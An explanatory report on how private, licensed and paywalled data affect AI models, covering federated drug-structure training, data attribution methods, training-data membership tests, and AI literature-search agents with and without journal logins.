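Drug companies want to know how a candidate drug will sit in the protein it is meant to block. OpenFold3, an open model in the style of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, predicts the positions of the atoms. It learned from public databases, and Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that only about 2% of the protein structures in them are paired with molecules. Drug companies have thousands more structures of proteins bound to their candidate drugs, determined in their own laboratories.

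Five of them (AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda) fine-tuned OpenFold3 on 20,167 of these structures using federated learning, in which each company trains the model on its own computers and shares what the model has learned, but not the data. Apheris, the Berlin company that runs the platform, reports in *Federated Learning* that the work took under ten weeks.

After training on private data, OpenFold3 placed 46.8% of drug molecules correctly on 1,056 structures held back for testing, up from 28.9%, according to Apheris. The share of high-quality predictions of the contact surface rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the new model beat every public one. This is unusually direct evidence for the value of private data, because the same model was tested before and after. However, the figures come from the company that sells the platform. Training on 20,000 new public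 structures instead would test whether it matters that the data were private, but that many may not exist, which is the companies' advantage.

Rivals without such data have some alternatives. *Pearl* (2025) describes a model trained on a large set of computer-generated pairs of proteins and drug molecules to make up for the shortage of real ones. Business Wire reports that the UK government has backed OpenBind, an open project that will fine-tune OpenFold3 on newly generated data. Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off of Google DeepMind, announced a powerful model in February 2026. Scientific American noted that its 27-page report gives little idea of how to achieve similar results, so outsiders can't tell whether Isomorphic's success comes from private data or better methods.

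### Does the licence matter, or the amount of text?

A developer who wants to release a model freely may prefer to train it only on text with a permissive licence. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, October 2026) measured how that choice affects performance on one medical task. The model reads a report of a randomised trial and decides whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference.

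The training set has 2,657 free-to-read articles from PubMed Central's open-access collection. Only 1,431 had licences that let anyone reuse them for any purpose. Most of the others barred commercial use or adapted versions, or came under a publisher's own terms. Li fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on all the articles, and separately on the permissive ones alone with the same settings. Accuracy was 1.23 percentage points lower with the permissive articles alone, or about 15 of the 1,218 test questions, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 2.07 points.

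The filter removed 46% of the articles, so this comparison changes both the licence and the amount of text. A model trained on 1,431 articles picked at random from the full set would separate the two effects. If it did as badly as the permissive model, the loss would come from having less text. It would also help to know which questions the permissive model got wrong. About half of the test articles have permissive licences, so if the kind of article mattered, the losses should fall mainly on the other half.

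Quantity is the more likely explanation, because a ban on commercial use doesn't change how a trial reports its results and all the articles came from the same public archive. But licences vary by journal and funder, so the excluded articles may cover different drugs or follow a different style. Either way the loss is modest, similar to the gain the Swiss researchers got from restoring medical pages. Training on the task made a bigger difference. Li's released model, which was trained using only the permissively licensed articles, answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, while Gemma 4 31B, a general model nearly eight times its size, answered 87.5% correctly from the same text without training on the task.

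### Private code

Software companies keep most of their code private, and coding models have learned mainly from public code. In *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data*, Ahmed, Bird and colleagues (2024) studied whether these models perform worse on code they can't have trained on. They tested two OpenAI models from before 2024 on functions from Microsoft's largest private codebases, after checking by hand that none of the code was public.

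The difference in accuracy between public code and Microsoft's code depended on the programming language. In C#, the better model predicted the next token correctly 71.3% of the time in public code and 71.6% in Microsoft's. In C++, its accuracy fell from 71.9% in public code to 64.4% in Microsoft's, and the share of whole lines it completed exactly fell from 33.5% to 21.6%.

Ahmed and colleagues attributed the C++ gap to identifiers, the names programmers give functions and variables, but by their figures identifiers explain only about half of it. Accuracy fell from 59.0% to 46.2% on identifiers and from 79.8% to 73.9% on other tokens, which made up about two thirds of the total.

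A company can narrow this gap without training a model. To summarise a function, the researchers searched for four similar functions with good summaries and put them in the prompt. A mixture of public examples and examples from Microsoft's own code worked best for both C++ and C#. Microsoft's examples alone worked better than public ones for C++, but public examples worked better for C# because there were more to choose from.

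The study measures how much worse a model performs on unfamiliar code, but not how much of that loss training on private code would recover. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this because they thought few companies would pay for such training. Google and Facebook had already trained models on their own code for internal use. A company that sells a coding assistant can also learn from which suggestions its users accept, as OpenAI can from ChatGPT conversations. Measuring how much those records help would require an ablation.

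### Images with a licence

Image developers who use only licensed data usually have less of it. Stable Diffusion 2, a widely used image generator from 2022, trained on images from LAION, a collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, a family of generators trained on about 70 million Creative Commons images, less than 3% as many. The images needed captions, so the team used another model to write them.

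Human raters scored the largest CommonCanvas model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, which suggests that most of LAION's images added little for a model of that size. This is weaker evidence about current generators, which are much better than the 2022 model and may need more images. The captioning model was also trained on web images, so CommonCanvas had some indirect benefit from unlicensed data.

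Licensing every training picture doesn't keep protected characters out of an image model's output. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows images of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man that a CommonCanvas model produced. A photographer can put a Creative Commons licence on a snapshot of someone in a Spider-Man costume without owning the rights to the character. The model may have learned the character from such snapshots, and the paper includes a Spider-Man picture labelled as coming from a dataset.

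*Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to train an image model without art, so that it would learn a style only from the few examples it is given. Its developers estimate that about a third of the images in one of Stable Diffusion's training sets, more than 191 million, contain artwork. They started from a collection of ordinary photographs and filtered out pictures of tapestries, logos and sculptures. In a sample of 10,000 pictures, filtering reduced the number with artwork from 315 to 72. At that rate, a collection of ten million would still include some 70,000 pictures with artwork.

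Companies with stock-photo libraries have more licensed images to train on. Adobe trains its Firefly image generator largely on its own licensed stock. Comparing Firefly with a model trained on scraped images would also reflect other differences between the two companies' methods, so it would not isolate the effect of the training images.

### When the model can look it up

A private archive can improve a model's answers without being part of its training, as Bloomberg's assistant and the Microsoft experiment show. Retrieval works well for questions whose answers are in a document, such as what a finance director said about profit margins last week. An archive's owner can also supply several models at once. Third Bridge, which sells more than 100,000 transcripts of interviews with industry experts, offers them through Bloomberg's Terminal and to users of ChatGPT and Claude.

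Retrieval also did well in electrocardiography, a medical speciality where most of the knowledge is written down. In *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) fine-tuned open models on the literature about electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and compared them with retrieval and with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a general model. Both fine-tuning and retrieval gave results competitive with Claude's, and a hospital could run either on its own computers, so patients' data would not have to leave the hospital.

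Retrieval helps much less with brain scans. A system could fetch similar old scans and their reports, but it would first have to recognise which scans are alike, and that is most of a radiologist's skill. Retrieval also helps much less with predicting how a new drug will sit in a protein, because nobody has yet determined the structure that a company would want to look up.

Private data produces a better model when the information is missing from the web, the task needs it, and the model can't find it by searching when asked a question. Most of BloombergGPT's financial text failed the first condition because it came from public websites. The hospital scans and the drug companies' molecular structures meet all three. Payment records do too, and because fraudsters change their methods, a rival's copy of last year's records would lose value each month while the payment company kept receiving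 new examples.

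## How a model's advantage is credited to a dataset

Suppose a company buys a newspaper's archive and trains a model that scores 67 on a test of news knowledge, while a rival's model scores 60. The archive may explain the gap, but so may more computing power, a better training recipe or more answers written by paid experts. Comparing the two finished models doesn't separate these effects. An ablation, such as the one in Norway's Mímir project, isolates the effect of the text by keeping the model's design fixed. A developer that added several archives at once still has to work out how much each one contributed to the gain.

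Researchers call this problem data attribution. It covers both the effect of a whole dataset, such as whether the archive made the model better at news questions, and the sources of a single answer, such as which articles contributed to it. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, describe the problem as "still largely unsolved", partly because commercial developers do not disclose their training data.

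### Two archives that overlap

The simplest measure is the leave-one-out value. The developer trains one model on the whole corpus D and another on D without the dataset S, then credits S with the difference between their benchmark scores, v(D) − v(D without S).

Leave-one-out values can understate what datasets contribute when they overlap. Suppose a developer can add the archives of a newspaper and a news agency. The newspaper printed many of the agency's stories, so each archive covers most of what the other does. The model scores 60 with neither archive, 66 with either one and 67 with both. Removing either archive lowers the score from 67 to 66, so each has a leave-one-out value of 1 point, although together they add 7. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which a dataset contains an exact copy of an item and removing one of the two changes nothing.

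The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the winnings of a team, avoids this problem. It is a dataset's average gain over all the orders in which the developer could add the datasets:

| Order | Newspaper's gain | Agency's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, then agency | 6 | 1 |
| Agency, then newspaper | 1 | 6 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Each archive now gets 3.5 points, and the two shares add up to the full 7. With n datasets, the value of S is the sum, over every group T of the other datasets, of

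|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! × [v(T with S) − v(T)]

where |T| is the number of datasets in the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the datasets in T come before S. With two archives, T is either empty or the other archive, and each case has a weight of one half.

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) brought this rule to machine learning and showed that, apart from a constant multiplier, it is the only one that meets three fairness conditions. A dataset that never changes the score gets a value of zero. Two datasets that always add the same amount get the same value. If the benchmark is a sum of separate scores, a dataset's value is the sum of its values for each score.

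### What each method would pay

Suppose each extra point earns the developer $1 million. If it pays each owner the leave-one-out value of their archive, it pays $2 million in total for a gain worth $7 million. It can also truthfully tell each owner that the model would lose only 1 point without that archive. The owners' best answer is to bargain together, because the model would lose all 7 points if the developer lost both archives.

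Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Suppose one company holds a set of exam questions, another holds the answers, and a model scores 67 if its developer has both and 60 otherwise. Removing either dataset lowers the score by 7 points, so leave-one-out credits the companies with a total of 14 points, twice the real gain. The Shapley value again gives each company 3.5 points.

Shapley values also have a weakness, because they depend on how the data is divided. If the newspaper listed its archive twice under different names, the two copies would together earn about 4.3 points, and the agency's share would fall to about 2.7. A payment scheme would have to detect such duplicates, which is hard because many sites republish one another's text.

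Ghorbani and Zou stress that a dataset has no fixed value, because its value depends on the training method, the test, and the rest of the data. They valued patient records from 22 British health centres as training data for a model that predicts colon cancer, and Nottingham's records had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest sign of the disease across all the centres, but Nottingham's patients with cancer were not significantly older than those without it. The same records might be useful for a model that predicts another illness.

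### Too many models to train

An exact Shapley value requires a trained model for every possible combination of datasets, or 2^n models for n datasets. Two archives would need four models, while the 30 sources in the Common Pile, the openly licensed corpus that Kandpal and colleagues built, would need more than a billion. Valuing every document separately is even less feasible. As *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) points out, measuring the value of one sample means training a new model from scratch.

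One shortcut is to average the gains over a random selection of orders. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 orders. For 30 sources that could still mean almost 2,000 training runs, so the method relies on small stand-in models. But a small model may benefit from different text than a large one, as the Norwegian and Swiss experiments suggest.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids retraining. Training consists of many small updates to the model's weights, each based on a batch of texts. The method estimates how much each text in a batch lowered the loss on a set of test texts, and adds up these amounts over the run. The estimate uses each text's gradient, which lists, for every weight, how fast the loss on that text changes as the weight changes. If a training text and a test text have similar gradients, learning from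 one also improves predictions of the other. The credit at each update is the step size multiplied by the dot product of the two gradients.

On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this estimate was generally within 10% of the true change at each update, and calculating it added almost no time to training. About 16% of the text in the Pile had a negative value, and the model learned faster and performed better without it. General text contributed most early in training, while text close to the subject of the test contributed most later.

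Wang and colleagues also found that a training text still contributed substantially when the test text was a complete rewrite of it. They conclude that some owners should receive royalties even when a model's output does not resemble their work. But copyright does not protect a topic or a fact, so a contribution of this kind does not by itself create a legal right to payment. The method also credits text only for its contribution to one particular training run. A developer cannot use it to work out how good the model would have been with other text in place of the archive.

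### Tracing an answer to its sources

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how a model's answer would change if one document had been missing from its training. For a training document z and a test text q, the influence of z on q is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss on the two texts. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss on the whole corpus curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how the rest of the corpus constrains some weights more than others. A high score means that z probably helped the model predict q.

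The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with a billion weights it has 10^18 entries, and researchers approximate it or leave it out. GradSim compares the gradients without it. TrackStar estimates it in blocks from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer from smaller tables. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point of lowest loss, but language models are rarely trained that far. Like leave-one-out, it considers one document at a time, so it can miss what a group of overlapping documents contributes together.

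Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the documents with high scores are the ones that taught the model. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained matching models without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical rule or stated a particular fact. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the matching model got wrong, so the removed sentences had evidently mattered. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

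In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the top ten were the right kind of sentence for the rule that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars". The share reached 51% for two other rules and 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". The share for reflexives was significantly higher in models trained on less text. For facts, it was at most 35% with a general corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three approximations. An ordinary keyword search found the right sentences for reflexives every time, matched the best influence method on one other rule, and did worse on the rest.

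Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the question. For reflexives, they included sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which could also help a model learn the rule, so it is unfair to count every miss as an error.

The problem is more serious for facts. Among the top ten sentences for facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 19% mentioned both the city and the country, and 66% mentioned only one of them. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." If a developer paid by influence score, pages that merely mention Dudamel might earn money from a question about who leads the New York Philharmonic, while the newspaper that reported his appointment might earn little. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation for this reason.

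Removing the sentences about a fact from the training data often did not remove the fact from the model. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered well fell by only 3.2 points, to 17.3%. The smaller models may have learned the answers from other sentences, or guessed them.

All these results come from models far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers trained each model only once. Larger models might give cleaner results, but in an earlier study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, which used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases.

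### Three claims about a text

Publishers cannot use these methods on ChatGPT because they have neither its weights nor its training corpus. They can only ask it questions, and the answers may help show whether the text was in the corpus, whether the model learned the text, or whether the model is better in general because of it. People often confuse these claims.

Training on an article may leave no detectable trace in the model. A model can have learned a novel's plot and characters from reviews and encyclopedia entries without having trained on the novel. A model that can fill in every missing name in a cookbook is not necessarily better at answering questions about chemistry, or even about cooking.

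### Guessing the missing name

In a name-cloze test, a researcher blanks out the only name in a short passage from a book and asks the model to fill it in. The researcher picks passages in which the context gives little help, such as one where somebody "dressed and hatted" comes in with a cup of tea and the missing name is Gerty. People who tried similar questions got none right.

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) used this test to estimate how much a book's presence in the pirated collection Books3 helped commercial models. The study covered 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, with up to 100 passages from each. Simply comparing the two groups would mislead, because people tend to pirate popular books, and models can also learn more about those books from the web.

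They got around this with publication years. Books3 has an uneven spread of years, with almost 14% of its books from 2013 and 2014 alone, probably because the site that supplied it was most active around then. A book from 2018 is much more likely to be in it than one from 2022. Suppose, for illustration, that Books3 holds 80% of the test books from one year and 30% of those from another, and that a model gets 1 percentage point more names right for the first year. If nothing else separates the years, being in Books3 is worth 1 / 0.5, or 2 points. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. These are the results:

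| Model | Average share of names right | Gain from being in Books3, in points | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 | none detectable |

The gains were larger for obscure books than for well-known ones, presumably because a model can learn about a bestseller from summaries and reviews. For the most popular books, the estimated effect was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling.

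The method depends on publication year affecting accuracy only through Books3, which is doubtful for recent books. OpenAI's training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo ends in September 2021, so the model could not have learned about a 2022 novel from Books3, reviews or anything else. Jia and Nagaraj controlled for each book's ratings and number of reviews on Goodreads, and the estimates for the OpenAI models hardly changed. But Goodreads reviews written after September 2021 do not show what was online when OpenAI collected its data.

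Another difficulty is that the researchers downloaded the text of all their test books from Library Genesis, which OpenAI has acknowledged using for GPT-3.5. Some of the books outside Books3 may therefore have been in OpenAI's corpus, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. On the other hand, if Library Genesis has a similar concentration of books from the 2010s, the method may attribute to Books3 what the model learned from other pirated copies. The study is good evidence that several commercial models learned from the full text of pirated books, but much weaker evidence about which collection the books came from.

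### Picking the original from its paraphrases

In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a multiple-choice quiz. They take a passage from a book, have a language model write three paraphrases, and ask the model under test which of the four is the original. They repeat the question in all 24 possible orders because models tend to favour certain letters. They then compare how often the model answers correctly for a book suspected of being in its training data and for books published after that data ends.

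On suspect books, ChatGPT picked the original 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%, against 25% for guessing. Ten people who took the quiz averaged 34% and did slightly better on the new books than on the old ones, so the old originals were not simply easier to spot. But most of the suspect books were bestsellers. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that websites often quote such books, so a model may recognise a line without having trained on the book. The test also needs many passages from each book. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it did only modestly better than chance on single passages with GPT-3.5.

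*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) applied DE-COP to partly paywalled technical books from O'Reilly Media. The publisher lets anyone read the start of each chapter and all of chapters one and four, and charges for the rest. The researchers split 34 of the books into 13,962 paragraphs and quizzed OpenAI's models on them. OpenAI had no licence for the books. Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, runs the publisher, and a foundation that bears its name paid for part of the work.

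They report the results as AUROC, the measure used earlier for hospital predictions. Here it is the probability that a model did better on a randomly chosen book from before its training cutoff than on one from after it. A model that had seen none of the books should score about 50%, and one that did better on every older book than on every newer one would score 100%. GPT-4o scored 82% on the paywalled text. The 19 older books and 5 newer ones made 95 pairs, and GPT-4o did better on the older book in about 78 of them.

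GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff, scored 56%, or exactly 50% when the researchers compared single paragraphs. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54%. The uncertainty is large because the test used so few books, and the 95% interval for GPT-4o runs from 60% to 96%.

GPT-4o's lower score of 64% on the free text from the same books is weak evidence that OpenAI favoured the paywalled parts. When the researchers compared the last free paragraph of each chapter with the first paywalled one, GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the free text, at 80% against 74%. They now treat the difference between free and paywalled text as secondary.

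### The risk of a false accusation

Critics of such tests object most to the use of dates. Older and newer texts differ in vocabulary and subject, so a test may detect a text's age and mistake it for evidence of training. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) reports that a program that only counted words, without using a language model, could separate the supposed training texts from the others in every dataset the researchers examined. On one collection of old books its AUROC was 97%, and it was still 89% after they cut the first and last tenth of each book.

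Rosenblat and colleagues have a partial answer, because their quiz compares each paragraph with paraphrases of itself, which share its subject and date. They also tested false cutoff dates. AUROC for single paragraphs was about 64% at the real cutoff, October 2023, and 53% to 58% at earlier false ones. Some later dates gave even higher scores than the real cutoff, and the researchers found that O'Reilly had put draft chapters of two of the five "unseen" books online early. If GPT-4o trained on those drafts, the study understates how much the model recognised, but only three clean books remain for comparison.

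GPT-4o Mini's low score is weak evidence that it was not trained on the books, because a smaller model memorises less and might score low even if it had been. GPT-4o's score does not show how the text got into its training data. All the books were on Library Genesis, although OpenAI says it did not train GPT-4o on downloads from there. Users may also have pasted passages into ChatGPT, or other websites may have quoted them.

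Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no test of this type can be convincing, however carefully researchers choose the books. To trust a positive result, a judge would need to know how often the test gives one for models that were not trained on the text. Measuring that would require training the same model many times without the text, which nobody outside the company can do.

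They illustrate the difficulty with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its corpus. Its model would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in a passage from the novel, because Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites are full of the name. The name-cloze test has the same weakness for famous books, though much less for the obscure ones on which Jia and Nagaraj found the largest effects.

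Zhang and colleagues prefer evidence that would be very unlikely by chance. A publisher could hide a random nine-digit number in each article. If a model assigns the real number a higher probability than 99% of the alternatives, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. A publisher could also give its text a hidden statistical pattern, known as a watermark, or get the model to recite a long and distinctive passage.

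None of these methods is easy to use for an existing archive. Random numbers and watermarks only work if the publisher adds them before the crawler arrives, and the scripts that clean web pages for training may strip out a hidden number. Recitation works for old text, but OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse it. DE-COP is getting harder to use as models improve. GPT-4o picked the original passage 78% of the time in books it was not supposed to have seen, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that the difference between seen and unseen paragraphs could disappear once this rate passes 96%, and today's leading models are much stronger than GPT-4o.

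However, a publisher may not need proof that would satisfy a judge. Rosenblat and colleagues want results like theirs to put pressure on developers to disclose their data and negotiate licences, and a reasonable suspicion may be enough for that.

### From knowing a book to being a better model

Jia and Nagaraj go too far when they write that their results refute the idea that "any single source has a negligible effect on model performance", because they measure performance by how well a model fills in names from the same books. A gain of 2.8 points on that test shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo retained something from the books, but not that it became better at reasoning, writing, or answering questions about anything else. They acknowledge that the test is narrow and that measuring general ability would require broader benchmarks, such as MMLU.

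Other indirect evidence has the same gap. A high licence fee shows that a developer expected a dataset to be useful, and an executive's praise for a model's command of news prose shows that the model learned the style. Neither shows how well the model would have performed if it had been trained on other text instead of the publisher's.

Wührl and colleagues note that a blanket licence, which covers a whole collection for one fee, can pay creators without tracing each answer to its source. It does less for reporters and scientists who depend on being known for their work. They need the model to name them when it uses their findings, but influence functions did worst at tracing facts to their source.

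## What paywalls withhold from AI tools that search the literature

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model learned anything from a paywalled article. Researchers can much more easily measure what a paywall withholds from an AI tool that searches for articles in response to a user's question, because they can run the same search with and without a subscription. A team led from the University of Manchester ran this comparison in the summer of 2026.

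### A search for 102 known articles

The Spanish plume is a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. In 2025 meteorologists published a review of the 102 journal articles from 1968 to 2023 that use the phrase. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find every peer-reviewed article containing "Spanish plume", without showing them the review, and checked the results against the review's list.

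Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42 of the articles, and ChatGPT's Deep Research mode found 40. Google's Gemini found 16, Anthropic's Claude Code 15, and the Claude website 7. Together they found 57. (Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so the true total may be higher.)

Codex and Claude Code run on the user's own computer and can use a browser in which the user has logged in to other sites. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran each of them twice with the same prompt, once with the browser's cookies cleared and once after signing in to Manchester's library subscriptions:

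| Articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 articles | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| Wiley journals (62 articles) | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Articles from before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Articles from 2020 onward | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

Wiley, which publishes the Royal Meteorological Society's journals, accounts for 32 of Codex's 40 extra articles and 41 of Claude Code's 64.

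Besides opening paywalled articles, the login gave the agents access to Web of Science, a subscription database for finding articles, and to websites that had blocked them as bots. The test therefore can't show how much of the gain came from reading paywalled text. It also covered only one topic, and each search was run once, so luck may explain some of the differences between the tools, though it is unlikely to explain a jump from 15 articles to 79.

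Full text was also unusually important for this task. In 84 of the 102 articles the plume comes up only in passing, so the phrase may not appear in the abstract, and a tool has to search the whole article to find it. A user who wanted only articles about the plume would probably lose less without full text. Even so, each tool's first searches found only 4 to 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume at length.

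### Barriers other than the subscription

The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free a year after publication, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles on the list, while Codex, which the site did not block, found 8.

Other articles, such as those from before about 2005 in Wiley's journal *Weather*, are online only as scanned images, so a search cannot match a phrase inside them. The five tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from before 2005, compared with 7 of the 11 older articles from other journals.

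Search databases differ in how much of an article they cover. Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183. But Google Scholar interrupted both agents, and *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes that it has no official API.

Some tools can't even rely on abstracts. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that 45.5% of the works in OpenAlex, a free index of research, had no English abstract in May 2024. One reason is that the index lacks abstracts for Elsevier and Springer Nature articles unless they are open access. *HiPaper* (2026), a tool for sorting through research papers, has abstracts, but its developers left out the full text because of copyright restrictions.

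### When the search itself is poor

A tool can also miss articles that it could have opened. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested Elicit, a paid research assistant, on four health reviews that had used conventional searches. Elicit found 39.5% of the relevant studies on average, while the original searches found 94.5%.

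*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence of what a tool loses when it is limited to open-access papers. But Lau and Golder conclude that Elicit's searching was more likely to blame than its access. Of the 91 relevant studies its search missed across the four reviews, 51 were both in the index it uses and free to read.

Other tests also suggest that searching is a weakness. *TaxoBench* (2026) reports that the best of seven research agents missed nearly 80% of the papers experts had cited, and that newer agents did little better. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that follows reference lists from paper to paper, which found about ten times the share of relevant papers that a keyword search did.

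The Manchester test changed only the login, not the prompt, so some form of access was the main limit there. But Codex still missed 20 articles after logging in.

### How much of the literature is closed

Weidener and colleagues built a research agent that reads only open-access papers because licensed access for programs costs too much. They estimate that such agents may miss about half of the relevant literature, depending on the field.

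National and industry counts of closed papers roughly agree. *Open-Access Publishing in a Global Context* (2025), from the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, classed 45% of papers published in 2022 as closed. *Uptake of Open Access (OA)*, from the publishers' trade association, STM, puts the closed share at 54% for 2024. Counts of recent papers can overstate how many will stay closed, because publishers open some articles after a delay. *Open Access Trends in Scholarly Publishing 2015–2024*, which uses OpenAlex data, puts the open share at 59% for articles from 2023 but 47% for those from 2024.

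Fields differ much more than these averages suggest. In the table below, the figure for astrophysics comes from *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026), and the figure for environmental and earth sciences comes from Elsevier's *open access insights on disciplinary and global growth*. The last row comes from Weidener and colleagues, who used sources from 2018. The other figures are calculated from the paper counts in *Does Open Access Foster Interdisciplinary Citation?* (2024). The sources cover different years and journals, so small differences mean little.

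| Field | Share of papers free to read |
|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 80.5% |
| Biology and biochemistry | 54% |
| Clinical medicine | 50% |
| Environmental and earth sciences | 41% |
| Computer science | 33% |
| Engineering | 29% |
| Pharmacy, chemical engineering | under 10% |

An agent that reads only free papers would have the full text of most astrophysics papers but, if the 2018 figures still hold, less than a tenth of chemical engineering papers. The agent may still learn from an abstract that a closed paper exists and what the researchers found, but usually not how they did the work.

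### What models cite from memory

Paywalls may also affect which papers a model remembers from training. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models to list papers from memory on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI. Most of the models were smaller ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser confirmed 40,529 of the 69,557 references in scholarly databases. The unconfirmed share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

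Between 77% and 92% of the confirmed references were open access, depending on the model. Naser compares this with a typical 50% to 55% for all published research, but gives no source for that figure and does not break it down by field. A rough estimate from the table above is that a model that ignored access would cite about 59% open papers. This estimate treats every AI paper as free, because the table's figure for computer science is probably too low for AI, where researchers often post free preprints. It also gives AI more weight, because the models' AI references were the most likely to be real.

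The models also favoured highly cited papers. Their confirmed references had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. Highly cited papers are more often free to read. NCSES found that papers free in a repository, or free in a journal that charges for others, were about 2.4 times as likely as closed ones to be among the most-cited 1%. Applying its 2020 citation figures to the mix of papers published in 2022 gives an open share of about 61% for the most-cited papers and 52% for all papers. That difference would raise the expected share by roughly 9 points, to about 68%.

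On these figures, the models lean towards open papers by about 9 to 24 points, not the 22 to 42 that Naser's baseline implies. A firmer estimate would compare each reference with equally cited papers on the same subject. Even a clear lean would not show that paywalls caused it by keeping text out of the corpus, since other websites may discuss free papers more often.

### Who is left out

Logging in helps only people who have access to the journals. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 376 researchers in 76 countries for *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*. In the Global North, 67% of respondents had access to Wiley's journals, which made the biggest difference in the Manchester test, compared with 42% in the Global South. For Springer Nature, the figures were 81% and 54%. Several researchers in Argentina said their government had recently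 withdrawn its national journal subscriptions.

Researchers without a subscription have other ways to get a paper. Nearly half of those in the Global South said they used Sci-Hub, a shadow library for research articles. Others email the author, but only 26% of the Global South researchers who had tried this got a reply more than half the time, compared with 44% in the Global North. Ibrahim and colleagues then sent 18,000 requests for paywalled articles from fictional PhD students and found that the students' apparent race affected how often authors replied. Paywalls had also led 9% of survey respondents in the Global South to change a student's thesis topic, compared with 2% in the North.

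AI search tools could widen this gap. If researchers in Manchester and Lagos give Codex the same prompt, the one in Manchester may get twice as many articles. The researcher in Lagos already had less to read before such tools existed, but an incomplete answer from an AI tool can look complete.

Naser warns that models may overlook researchers in lower-resource settings because their work is less likely to be open access. NCSES figures for 2022 fit that warning for lower-middle-income countries, where 57% of papers were closed, compared with 39% for high-income countries. They don't fit it for low-income countries, where only 24% were closed. In India, the closed share rose from 60% in 2012 to 69% in 2022. These figures come from a database that requires English titles and abstracts, so they leave out many local journals.

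### Could a subscription replace training?

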